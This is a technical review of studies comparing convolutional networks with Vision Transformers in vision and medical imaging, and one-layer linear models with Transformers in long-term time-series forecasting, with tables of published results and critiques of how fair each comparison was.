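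| | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet with depthwise convolutions | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| The same, with 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, with all three features | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

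The patches alone closed most of the robustness gap but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.2 points. Xiao and colleagues' convolutional stem, which had made Vision Transformers more accurate on ordinary images, improved this CNN's robustness less than patches did, leaving its mCE at 48.4. The better first layer therefore depends on whether ordinary or corrupted images matter more.

Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen the features using the same test sets on which they report results. This may inflate the final network's scores, although three runs with different seeds gave similar results. ConvNeXt-T is a cleaner test because its designers chose its parts by ordinary ImageNet accuracy. It also beat DeiT-S on all four shifted datasets, with 18.9% on Stylized-ImageNet and an mCE of 41.6, but it is 2.3 points more accurate on ordinary images.

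ImageNet-A is the exception. DeiT-S scored 19.9% there, compared with 14.0% for the best of four modified ResNets and 7.0% for ResNet-50. With 320-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones, DeiT-S scored 23.6% and the best modified ResNet scored 22.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual, which would make resolution matter more.

### Robustness after fine-tuning, 2025

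The largest recent comparison covers a different situation, adapting a pretrained network to a small dataset so that it resists altered images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks with adversarial training on six datasets, tuning the settings separately for each combination. It tested them on unaltered images, three types of adversarial change and common corruptions. ConvNeXt-B with ordinary supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection ranked first, followed by two hybrids of convolution and attention. A CNN did best on each of the six datasets.

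This design avoids the main weakness of the 2021 studies because no family has to use another's settings. But the study gave each network the same tuning compute, so networks that train faster were tuned with more trials. The networks had 5 to 90 million weights, and the study notes that attention models may do better at larger sizes. It did not use ImageNet-A, the one dataset where DeiT-S had kept its lead over the modified ResNets.

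## Vision comparisons at larger scale and in medical imaging, 2023 to 2026

Most studies in which CNNs matched Vision Transformers used networks with fewer than 100 million weights and at most 14 million training images. By 2023, the usual reply was that Transformers outperform CNNs when given more data and compute. The evidence for this was mixed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that Vision Transformers needed less compute than CNNs when pretrained on JFT, but the only CNNs they tested were ResNets. Xiao and colleagues found that plain Vision Transformers gained more than CNNs from ImageNet-21k, but Liu and colleagues found that ConvNeXt kept up with Swin after the same pretraining.

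### CNNs pretrained on four billion images

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether CNNs can compete with Vision Transformers at large scale, using NFNets, a family of CNNs from 2021. They pretrained NFNets of several depths and widths on JFT-4B, a private collection of about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 categories. The runs lasted 0.25 to 8 epochs and used 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. The team kept the published architecture and training procedure and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate, separately for each training length.

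The loss on held-out images fell along a straight line when plotted against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, as it does for language models. The networks were then trained on ImageNet-1k for 50 epochs with SAM, using 384-pixel images, and tested at 480 pixels. The largest, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% top-1 accuracy, or 90.4% with repeated augmentation. The best published NFNet without extra data had reached 86.8%.

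Smith and colleagues compared these results with published scores for three large Vision Transformers. To put the costs on one scale, they measured the Transformers' training speed on TPU-v4 chips and estimated how long pretraining would have taken:

| Model | Pretraining images | TPU-v4 core-hours | TPU-v3 core-hours | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 250,000 (estimate) | 90.3 |
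| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 (estimate) | 210,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 (estimate) | 230,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 (estimate) | over 500,000 | 90.45 |

The CNN needs the least compute of the four on TPU-v4 chips, for which its designers had optimized it. On the older TPU-v3, it needs about 19% more compute than ViT-g/14. (The paper prints the TPU-v3 estimate as 250 core-hours, evidently a misprint for 250,000.) Any claim that one family is slightly more efficient would therefore depend on the chip.

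The two sides of this comparison were matched only on pretraining compute. The Transformer scores come from earlier papers, which used their own procedures for the final training on ImageNet and a slightly smaller version of JFT. Smith and colleagues did not match the networks' size or speed. They also trained no CNN with as much compute as ViT-G/14, so the result doesn't cover compute beyond 110,000 core-hours. All four scores lie within 0.25 points of each other on a single test, which may now be too easy to distinguish such models. Still, the experiment refutes the belief that CNNs cannot make use of billions of images. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network, and that many earlier papers had compared Vision Transformers with weak CNNs.

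### Separating the architecture from the pretraining

Most users download a pretrained network and adapt it to their task, so they choose its architecture, pretraining method and pretraining dataset together. In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023) compared publicly available pretrained networks using more than 1,500 training runs. The tasks were classification on six datasets (including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft, satellite images and chest X-rays), object detection and segmentation, image retrieval, and classification and detection on test images that differed systematically from the training images. The researchers gave every network the same number of tuning attempts on each task. For each test, they expressed a network's score as standard deviations above or below the average of all networks, then combined these scores into a ranking.

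ConvNeXt-B, pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, ranked first. SwinV2-B, pretrained similarly, ranked second, and a plain ViT-B trained with CLIP to match 2 billion images with their captions ranked third. A CNN led in five of the six task groups, and SwinV2-B led in ordinary classification. The study also found Vision Transformers more vulnerable than CNNs to PGD attacks, contrary to the early claim that they were more robust to adversarial attacks.

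The ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks were pretrained differently. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, ViT-B's accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 85.2% depending on its pretraining, a wider gap than the one between architectures. ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 4.7 points (83.9% against 79.2%) when both used only labelled ImageNet-1k images, and by 1.3 points (85.9% against 84.5%) with ImageNet-21k. The 4.7-point lead reflects an undertrained Transformer, since Touvron and colleagues had already reached 83.8% with ViT-B on ImageNet-1k alone.

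ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which are similar in size, allow a closer comparison. Goldblum and colleagues tested both after ordinary supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k, and after pretraining on the same images with DINO, a self-supervised method, meaning one that uses no labels:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | ResNet-50, supervised | ViT-S, supervised | ResNet-50, DINO | ViT-S, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
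| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 84.7 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 86.5 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 73.7 |
| Aircraft | 55.3 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 48.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.3 | 95.5 | 98.7 | 89.1 |

On flowers and aircraft, ViT-S wins by 6 to 10 points with supervised pretraining and loses by 20 to 26 with DINO. ViT-S's very low DINO scores may come from the small range of learning rates that Goldblum and colleagues tried. Either way, testing only one pretraining method would have led to the wrong general conclusion about these architectures.

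The detection tests put plain Vision Transformers at a further disadvantage. Earlier work had found that they need long training schedules and a changed detection design to do well. Goldblum and colleagues used a shorter schedule and avoided most of these changes to treat all networks alike, and they state that Transformers might do better with the more compute-intensive setup.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that a network's relative score rose with the size of its pretraining dataset, much more strongly for Vision Transformers (a rank correlation of 0.72) than for CNNs (0.33). The score also correlated more strongly with the number of weights for Vision Transformers (0.58) than for CNNs (0.35). Apart from one image-generation model, the study included nothing larger than ConvNeXt-B, and the researchers thought Transformers might pull ahead at much larger sizes.

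### The plain Vision Transformer against its successors

By 2023, researchers had also designed dozens of modified Transformers that they claimed were more efficient than the plain design. Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023), in *Which Transformer to Favor*, retrained more than 45 models with the DeiT III recipe, for 90 epochs on ImageNet-21k and 50 on ImageNet-1k. They compared accuracy with four measures of efficiency, which were speed and memory use in both training and inference. A model is Pareto optimal on one of these measures if no other model is both more efficient on that measure and more accurate.

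The plain Vision Transformer was Pareto optimal on three of the four efficiency measures, but hybrids of convolution and attention did better on inference memory. A stronger baseline partly explains this result. ViT-S scored 82.5% in this study, compared with 79.8% under the original DeiT recipe. Half of the newer models whose published scores Nauen and colleagues list had used recipes derived from DeiT's. Swin-S and the larger ViT-B were almost equal in accuracy (84.9% and 84.8%).

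The study is much weaker evidence about CNNs. Its only classic CNN is ResNet-50, which scored 77.9% with this Transformer recipe, below the 80.4% Wightman and colleagues had reached without any extra data. FocalNet-S, which combines information across positions with convolutions instead of attention, reached 84.9%, matching the best Transformers. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On a set of car photographs, ResNet-50 scored 92.6%, ahead of ViT-B at 92.0%.

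### Retesting Transformers in medical imaging

In 3D medical image segmentation, a network labels every point of a CT or MRI scan as a category such as liver, tumor or background. The standard network is the U-Net, a CNN that shrinks the image in steps and then enlarges it, passing fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. In 2018, researchers at the German Cancer Research Center released nnU-Net, a program that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset. Many later papers reported that Transformers, and then state-space models, did better. A state-space model such as Mamba processes a sequence while updating a running summary of it, which takes less computation than comparing all pairs of tokens.

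Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retested these claims. They list four faults in how the field had validated new methods:

- **Unequal extras.** Papers credited a new layer with gains that came from something else the baseline lacked, such as residual connections (shortcuts around layers), extra training data, pretraining, more computing power or an average over 20 models.
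- **Badly configured baselines.** Many papers compared their method with a hand-configured U-Net and omitted nnU-Net or any other standardized baseline.
- **Too few or unsuitable datasets.** The median paper used three.
- **Inconsistent reporting.** Some papers used small test sets of their own choosing or reported only some of the organs in a dataset.

Isensee and colleagues then trained 19 configurations from scratch on six datasets, with one exception that kept its default pretrained weights. Each run had to fit on a single graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The score is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the predicted region and B the true one, so 100% means perfect overlap. The table shows ten of the configurations:

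| Dice (%) | BTCV (abdomen, 30 scans) | ACDC (heart, 200) | LiTS (liver, 131) | BraTS (brain, 1,251) | KiTS (kidney, 489) | AMOS (abdomen, 360) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNNs* | | | | | | | |
| nnU-Net, original | 83.1 | 91.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 9 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | 83.4 | 91.7 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 35 |
| MedNeXt L (small filters) | 84.7 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 68 |
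| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 83.7 | 91.9 | 80.6 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 24 |
| *Transformers and hybrids* | | | | | | | |
| SwinUNETR | 78.9 | 91.3 | 76.5 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR-V2 | 80.9 | 92.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 15 |
| nnFormer | 80.9 | 92.4 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 8 |
| CoTr | 82.0 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 | 18 |
| *State-space models* | | | | | | | |
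| U-Mamba Bot | 83.5 | 91.8 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 24 |
| U-Mamba Enc | 82.4 | 91.2 | 80.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 47 |

The four Transformers scored below the original nnU-Net in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were nnFormer and SwinUNETR-V2 on ACDC. Their advantage may not come from attention, because resampling the ACDC scans to a different spacing between image points raised nnU-Net ResEnc L from 91.7% to 92.6%. ResEnc L and MedNeXt L, which uses ConvNeXt blocks, took several times longer to train than the Transformers, but the original nnU-Net took only 9 hours.

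U-Mamba is the clearest example of the first fault. It has residual connections, but its designers compared it with a U-Net that lacked them. When Isensee and colleagues switched off only the Mamba layers, the scores differed from U-Mamba Bot's by less than 0.3 points, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the residual connections explain the reported gain.

Isensee and colleagues also measured how well each dataset can separate methods. They divided the spread of scores between methods by the spread of a single method's scores across the five parts of the data. The ratio was highest for AMOS (4.7), KiTS (4.4) and ACDC (3.6). It was just under 1 for BTCV, one of the most popular benchmarks, where noise can exceed the differences between methods. Without three weak configurations from another framework, Auto3DSeg, the ratio for ACDC drops to about 1, and only AMOS and KiTS still separate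 the methods well. On those two, the original nnU-Net beats every Transformer by 0.6 to 10.2 points.

The strongest objection is that nnU-Net may have been better tuned than the Transformers. Isensee and some of his colleagues had built nnU-Net, and its automatic configuration is the product of years of work. The Transformers used their designers' configuration or the default, with a lower learning rate only if training failed to converge. DeiT had shown how much a Transformer can gain from a training recipe designed for it. The results within Auto3DSeg are evidence against a simple bias toward nnU-Net. There, a CNN also beat SwinUNETR on all six datasets, even though SwinUNETR was the only configuration with pretrained weights. Isensee and colleagues limit their conclusion to training from scratch on datasets of this size, and say that Transformers may do better with more data and better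 pretraining.

### A Transformer that catches up with the U-Net

A year later, a largely overlapping team repeated the test in *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025), training nine popular Transformer-based segmentation networks and a default nnU-Net under identical settings. Eight scored below nnU-Net on a set of abdominal scans, and all nine did on kidney tumors. The team then replaced the Transformer blocks with a step that does nothing and retrained the networks. Six of the nine lost less than 3% of their score, and some improved. Most of these networks contain many convolutions, which evidently can segment nearly as well without the Transformer blocks. The networks that did depend on their Transformer blocks were among the weakest.

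Wald and colleagues increased the training set in steps to 1,000 scans. The benefit of the Transformer blocks grew with more data in only four of the nine networks, and only CoTr overtook the U-Net, at the largest training set sizes.

They then built a better Transformer, starting from a plain Vision Transformer with patches of 16 × 16 × 16 points, which averaged 77.0% Dice on four development datasets. Patches of 8 × 8 × 8 raised this to 79.4%, a position code based on the distance between tokens raised it to 87.3%, and smaller changes brought it to 87.9%. They then replaced the single patch layer with several small overlapping convolutions, similar to the convolutional stem Xiao and colleagues gave Vision Transformers in 2021. This version, PrimusV2, reached 88.9%, compared with 87.5% for the default nnU-Net and 88.7% for ResEnc L.

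The final test covered nine datasets, five of which had played no part in development:

| Average Dice (%) | Weights (millions) | Four development datasets | Five new datasets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, default | 31 | 86.3 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| nnU-Net ResEnc L | 102 | 87.8 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| MedNeXt L | 62 | 88.0 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| PrimusV2-M | 147 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 81.4 |

PrimusV2 matches the best CNNs overall, so Transformers can work in this field, but Wald and colleagues do not claim a gain over CNNs. On the five new datasets, PrimusV2 is no better than the default nnU-Net, which has about a fifth as many weights. ResEnc L also loses most of its lead on those datasets, so they may separate the models less well. ResEnc, the stronger nnU-Net, has become a standard point of comparison. For example, *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for cancer detection, includes it as its modernized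 baseline.

### CNNs and Vision Transformers with the same teacher

Large self-supervised models offer another way to hold pretraining equal. Meta's DINOv3 is a Vision Transformer with 6.7 billion weights, trained without labels. *DINOv3* (2025) reports how its developers distilled this model into smaller Vision Transformers and also into four ConvNeXts, so both families learned from the same teacher. The paper compares the ConvNeXts only with older, supervised ConvNeXts, but its results allow a comparison with the Transformers at similar numbers of operations:

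| | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-S+ | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 89 | 29 | 198 | 86 |
| Operations per 512-pixel image (billions) | 81 | 79 | 152 | 216 |
| ImageNet with improved labels (%) | 89.2 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-R (%) | 78.2 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings (%) | 61.3 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| ADE20k, segmentation (% overlap) | 46.3 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 51.8 |

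At about 80 billion operations, the CNN is better at recognizing what an image shows, by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 9.4 on ImageNet-R, while the Transformer is better at labelling each region of the image, by 2.5 points. ConvNeXt-L also beats ViT-B at recognition and trails it at region labelling, with 30% fewer operations. When models are matched by number of weights instead, ViT-B leads the similarly sized ConvNeXt-B on three of the four tests. The teacher model may also give the Transformers an advantage, since they share its design.

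Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, further trained two of these DINOv3 networks, the CNN ConvNeXt-B and the Transformer ViT-B/16, on seven collections totalling 816,183 chest X-rays. They compared the networks by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a given finding than to one without it. With 512-pixel images, ConvNeXt-B led by 0 to 1.0 points on the six adult collections, for example 82.3% against 81.3% on ChestX-ray14. On the children's X-rays, the choice of network made no significant difference. Going from 512 to 1,024 pixels multiplied the time per epoch by 3.6 for ConvNeXt-B and by 7.9 for ViT-B/16, but rarely improved either network's performance.

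*NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) describes a system that finds changes between satellite images. Its predictions overlapped with the true changes by 85.2% using ConvNeXt-L, 83.0% using a ViT-L pretrained on satellite images, and 83.3% using the much larger ViT-H+. The CNN did better here, unlike on ADE20k, which is also a region-labelling task. The result comes from one dataset and one system, and reading out the networks' features differently might reverse it.

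### Why practice settled on Vision Transformers

Most large vision models since 2023 have been Vision Transformers. If CNNs are about as accurate with equal compute, other properties of the Transformer design, not accuracy, would have to explain this.

One advantage of Transformers is that they can skip part of their input. Many self-supervised methods hide most of an image and train the network to fill in what is missing. A Vision Transformer leaves out the hidden tokens, while an ordinary CNN still has to process the full grid. Wald and colleagues found that hiding 80% of the tokens instead of 50% cut the memory use of their largest Primus model, a Transformer, from 10.8 to 6.5 gigabytes, while the CNN ResEnc L used 10.0 gigabytes in both cases.

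The same property also helps with ordinary training. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) introduced NaViT, a Vision Transformer that drops some tokens and packs images of different sizes into one sequence. In pretraining on JFT, NaViT matched the best standard Vision Transformer in the study with a quarter of the compute. Smith and colleagues compared their CNNs with Transformers trained in the standard way, so this result also matters for accuracy at equal compute. If a similar saving carried over to their much larger models, the Transformers would be ahead.

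A second reason is that tokens make it easy to combine images with other data. A model can process image and text tokens in one sequence with the same layers. Smith and colleagues call this a practical advantage of Vision Transformers, and Wald and colleagues give it as a reason to want a competitive Transformer in medicine, where a model might write a report from a scan.

The third reason is that methods and pretrained weights accumulate around a common design. Wald and colleagues point out that leading self-supervised methods, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, all use Vision Transformers, and that medical imaging has trouble adopting such advances while its best networks are CNNs. The sizes in the DINOv3 family reflect the same preference, with distilled Vision Transformers of up to 840 million weights and ConvNeXts of only up to 198 million. The developers offer the ConvNeXts mainly for devices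 with limited computing power, partly because engineers have more experience storing CNN weights at lower precision.

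## One-layer linear models against forecasting Transformers, 2022

The simpler models that caught up with Transformers in vision were still deep networks with millions of weights, but those in time-series forecasting had just a single layer of weighted sums. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2022 that these one-layer models made smaller errors on nine datasets than five Transformers designed for long-term forecasting, often by 20% or more. Much of that margin came from giving the linear models more past data as input. When both kinds of model used 96 past time steps, a linear model still beat the best of the Transformers in about two thirds of the comparisons, but often by only a few percent.

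### Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer

The original Transformer has two practical problems with long series. The cost of its attention grows with the square of the window length L. The model also writes its output one step at a time, as a translation program writes words, which is slow when the output is hundreds of steps long. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informer*, changed both. To save computation, Informer scores each query vector q_i by how unevenly it matches the key vectors k_j:

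M(q_i) = max_j (q_i · k_j / √d) − mean_j (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. A query that matches a few time steps much better than the rest gets a high score. A query that matches all of them about equally would produce something close to a plain average anyway. Informer therefore computes full attention only for the 5 · ln L highest-scoring queries, about 23 of them when L is 96, and uses the plain average for the others.

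The second change is that Informer predicts all future values in one pass. Its final stage receives recent known values followed by zeros, which are placeholders for the future values and carry their dates, and it fills in all the zeros together. Zhou and colleagues reported that, when forecasting several variables at once, Informer's MSE was 26.6% lower than that of older neural networks at a horizon of 168 steps and 34.3% lower at 720.

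Autoformer moved further from ordinary attention. It uses a moving average to split a series into a smooth trend and a seasonal remainder. It then compares the series with copies of itself shifted by different lags, keeps the few lags that match best, and combines the shifted copies (*A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, 2025). On hourly electricity data, a lag of 24 would typically match well. *Autoformer* (Wu et al., 2021) reported a 38% relative improvement on six benchmarks.

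FEDformer keeps the split into trend and remainder but works on a random selection of the frequencies that make up the series. *FEDformer* (2022) reports prediction errors 14.8% lower than those of the best earlier methods when forecasting several variables at once and 22.6% lower when forecasting a single variable, again on six datasets. Two of the three leading forecasting Transformers had therefore replaced self-attention by the time the linear models appeared, so their results are limited evidence about attention.

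### Direct and iterated forecasting

A model can forecast many steps in two ways. An iterated forecaster learns to predict one step and then treats its own prediction as data:

x̂(t+1) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …), then x̂(t+2) = f(x̂(t+1), x(t), …), and so on.

A direct forecaster predicts all T steps at once from the real past. An iterated one predicts a step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors compound. Suppose each value is on average 0.99 times the one before, and the model has learned 0.98. One step ahead, the forecast is off by about 1%. After 96 steps, the true factor is 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.38 and the model's is 0.98⁹⁶ ≈ 0.14, so the forecast is less than half the correct value. A direct model avoids this by estimating the 96-step factor from the data, but it has to estimate a separate relationship for every future step. Zeng and colleagues therefore expect iteration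 to work better for short horizons with an accurate one-step model, and direct forecasting for long ones.

The forecasting Transformers predicted directly, while according to Zeng and colleagues every other kind of model in those papers' tables was iterated. Zhou and colleagues confirm this for the recurrent networks (such as LSTMs) in *Informer*. Their results for one variable of ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from a power transformer, fit the suspicion that the difference mattered:

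| Model | Forecasting method | MSE, 24 steps | MSE, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | One pass | 0.098 | 0.269 |
| Informer with ordinary attention | One pass | 0.092 | 0.257 |
| LogTrans (Transformer) with Informer's output stage | One pass | 0.103 | 0.273 |
| Reformer (Transformer) | Step by step | 0.222 | 2.112 |
| LSTMa (recurrent network) | Step by step | 0.114 | 0.683 |
| DeepAR (recurrent network) | Step by step | 0.107 | 0.658 |
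| ARIMA (classical statistics) | Step by step | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Prophet (curve fitted to dates) | Neither | 0.115 | 2.735 |

One day ahead, almost all the models have similar errors. Thirty days ahead, the three that forecast in one pass have errors below 0.28, and all the others have errors above 0.65. Reformer is also a Transformer, but it forecasts step by step and does worse than the LSTM. Prophet fits a trend and seasonal curves to the calendar and does not use its own forecasts as inputs, so describing every baseline as iterated is slightly too broad.

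Zhou and colleagues also ran a more direct test, replacing the one-pass output of one version of Informer with step-by-step output. This nearly doubled the error at 480 steps, from 0.198 to 0.392, but hardly changed it at 336 steps (0.207 in one pass, 0.201 step by step). LSTMa was already far behind Informer at 336 steps, with an error of 0.590 against 0.222. Step-by-step output therefore explains part of the older models' deficit, but probably not all of it.

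Some baselines seem to have had other problems. On ETTh2, ARIMA's error was 3.554 at 24 steps and 2.878 at 720. Accumulating errors would make its error rise with the horizon, so ARIMA probably fitted this series badly from the start. DeepAR, another iterated baseline, did fit the Electricity dataset and beat Informer there at every horizon up to 336 steps, with an error of 0.315 against 0.447 at 168 steps.

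These comparisons lacked a simple model that forecasts directly. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the Transformers' gains came largely from direct forecasting, and built the simplest direct forecaster they could to test this.

### Linear, DLinear and NLinear

Zeng and colleagues call the family LTSF-Linear. The basic model, Linear, is the one from the start of the report, X̂ = WX, where X is the look-back window and W is a T × L weight matrix shared by all variables. Linear does not use dates as input. The other two models each add a preprocessing step.

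DLinear borrows the decomposition that Autoformer uses. It computes a moving average over 25 steps, about a day of hourly data, and calls the result the trend. It subtracts the trend from the series to get the remainder, applies a separate table of weights to each, and adds the two forecasts:

X̂ = W_trend · X_trend + W_rem · (X − X_trend)

A moving average is a weighted sum, so a single table of weights can represent any forecast that DLinear can. At most, DLinear makes good weights easier to learn. Later work proved that the linear variants are nearly equivalent.

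NLinear subtracts the last observed value x_L from the whole window, applies the weights, and adds the value back:

X̂ = W(X − x_L) + x_L

If the whole series moves up by 3 units between training and testing, NLinear's forecast also moves up by exactly 3. Plain Linear's forecast for each future step rises by 3 times the sum of the weights for that step, so it rises by only 2.4 if they add up to 0.8. Zeng and colleagues found clear shifts of this kind between the training and test periods in ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI, a weekly record of influenza-like illness in the United States.

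### The main comparison

Zeng and colleagues compared the linear models with five Transformers on nine datasets and four horizons each. They also included Repeat, which forecasts that the last observed value will continue forever. The table gives a selection, as MSE:

| Dataset and horizon | Linear | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
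| Electricity, 96 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Electricity, 720 | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.373 | 1.647 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.082 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| Exchange, 720 | 0.964 | 1.033 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 | 0.823 |
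| ETTh1, 96 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.472 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 1.181 | 1.339 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.289 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 3.755 | 0.432 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.698 | 0.394 | 0.605 | 0.463 | 0.515 | 3.647 | 0.588 |
| ETTm1, 96 | 0.308 | 0.306 | 0.299 | 0.379 | 0.505 | 0.672 | 1.214 |
| ETTm2, 96 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.365 | 0.266 |
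| ILI, 24 weeks | 1.947 | 1.683 | 2.215 | 3.228 | 3.483 | 5.764 | 6.587 |

The best linear model's reduction in error relative to FEDformer ranges from 48% on ILI at 24 weeks to less than 1% on ETTh1 at 96 steps. Informer does far worse than the two later Transformers, and on ETTh2 its error is more than six times Repeat's.

The Transformers look worst on Exchange, a set of daily exchange rates, but these results are also the least informative about forecasting skill. At 96 days, Repeat's error is 0.081, the same as DLinear's and 45% lower than FEDformer's (0.148). At 720 days, it is 31% lower than FEDformer's. Two of the three linear models do worse than Repeat there, so they had little to learn from this dataset either. Zeng and colleagues think the Transformers overfitted sudden jumps in the training data.

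The linear models also cost far less to run. Zeng and colleagues measured this on Electricity with L = 96 and T = 720:

| Model | Weights | Time per forecast (ms) | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 139,700 | 0.4 | 687 |
| Original Transformer, one-pass output | 13.6 million | 26.8 | 6,091 |
| Informer | 14.4 million | 49.3 | 3,869 |
| Autoformer | 14.9 million | 164.1 | 7,607 |
| FEDformer | 20.7 million | 40.5 | 4,143 |

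FEDformer has about 150 times as many weights as DLinear and takes 100 times as long to run. All three newer Transformers were meant to be more efficient than the original, but they are slower than it in this test. They have little chance to show an advantage with a window of 96 steps, though. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary attention ran out of memory on a 32-gigabyte graphics card at an input of 1,440 steps, while Informer handled 2,880.

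The efficiency and accuracy figures also describe different versions of DLinear. The version behind the accuracy results uses an input window of 336 steps and has about 484,000 weights, still only a fortieth as many as FEDformer.

### Unequal inputs and selective reporting

The linear models in the main comparison took 336 past time steps as input, while the Transformers took 96. Zeng and colleagues state this in an appendix, but in the main text they describe the comparison as following the setting of earlier papers. On hourly data, only the longer window contains a full weekly cycle.

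An appendix table that Zeng and colleagues made for another purpose, to test DLinear's decomposition, happens to give DLinear's errors with 96 steps. The comparison at a horizon of 336 steps changes a good deal:

| MSE at T = 336 | DLinear, L = 336 | DLinear, L = 96 | FEDformer, L = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.206 | 0.214 |
| Traffic | 0.436 | 0.605 | 0.621 |
| Weather | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.339 |
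| Exchange | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.460 |
| ETTh1 | 0.439 | 0.481 | 0.459 |
| ETTh2 | 0.448 | 0.504 | 0.496 |
| ETTm1 | 0.369 | 0.413 | 0.445 |
| ETTm2 | 0.281 | 0.336 | 0.325 |

With the longer window, DLinear beats FEDformer on all eight datasets. When both models use 96 steps, it wins on five. Its lead falls from 30% to 3% on Traffic and from 21% to 4% on Electricity, but remains large on Weather and Exchange. With equal windows, DLinear has the lower error in 21 of the 32 comparisons across datasets and horizons. FEDformer has the lower error at all four horizons on ETTh1 and at three of four on ETTh2.

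The appendix table may understate what linear models can do with 96 steps because it leaves out NLinear, which does best on the ETTh datasets in the main comparison. The Transformers also receive the date and hour of each step, which the linear models do not, so they can tell a Saturday from a Monday without seeing a full week. Even so, when both read the same past values, a linear model with about 18,000 to 140,000 weights, depending on the horizon, performed about as well as a Transformer with about 20 million, so the result does not depend on the longer window.

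The comparison's other weaknesses matter less. Zeng and colleagues ran the linear models, Repeat and one Transformer, Pyraformer, themselves, but copied the results for the other four Transformers from the FEDformer paper. When they reran FEDformer on ETTh1 for a later test, its error at 720 steps was 0.468 instead of the copied 0.506, which cuts NLinear's lead at that horizon from 13% to 6%. The rerun and copied numbers are close at the other horizons on this dataset.

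The reported improvement of linear models uses the best of Linear, NLinear and DLinear in each row, chosen by test error, which inflates the gain. On Exchange at 720 days, the reported improvement is DLinear's 46%, while NLinear improves on FEDformer by only 14%. Linear models would still win without this selection, because NLinear alone has a lower MSE than every Transformer in all 36 rows. The one apparent exception, Pyraformer's MSE of 1.420 on ILI, must be a misprint, because the MAE beside it is 2.012 and an MAE cannot exceed the square root of the MSE.

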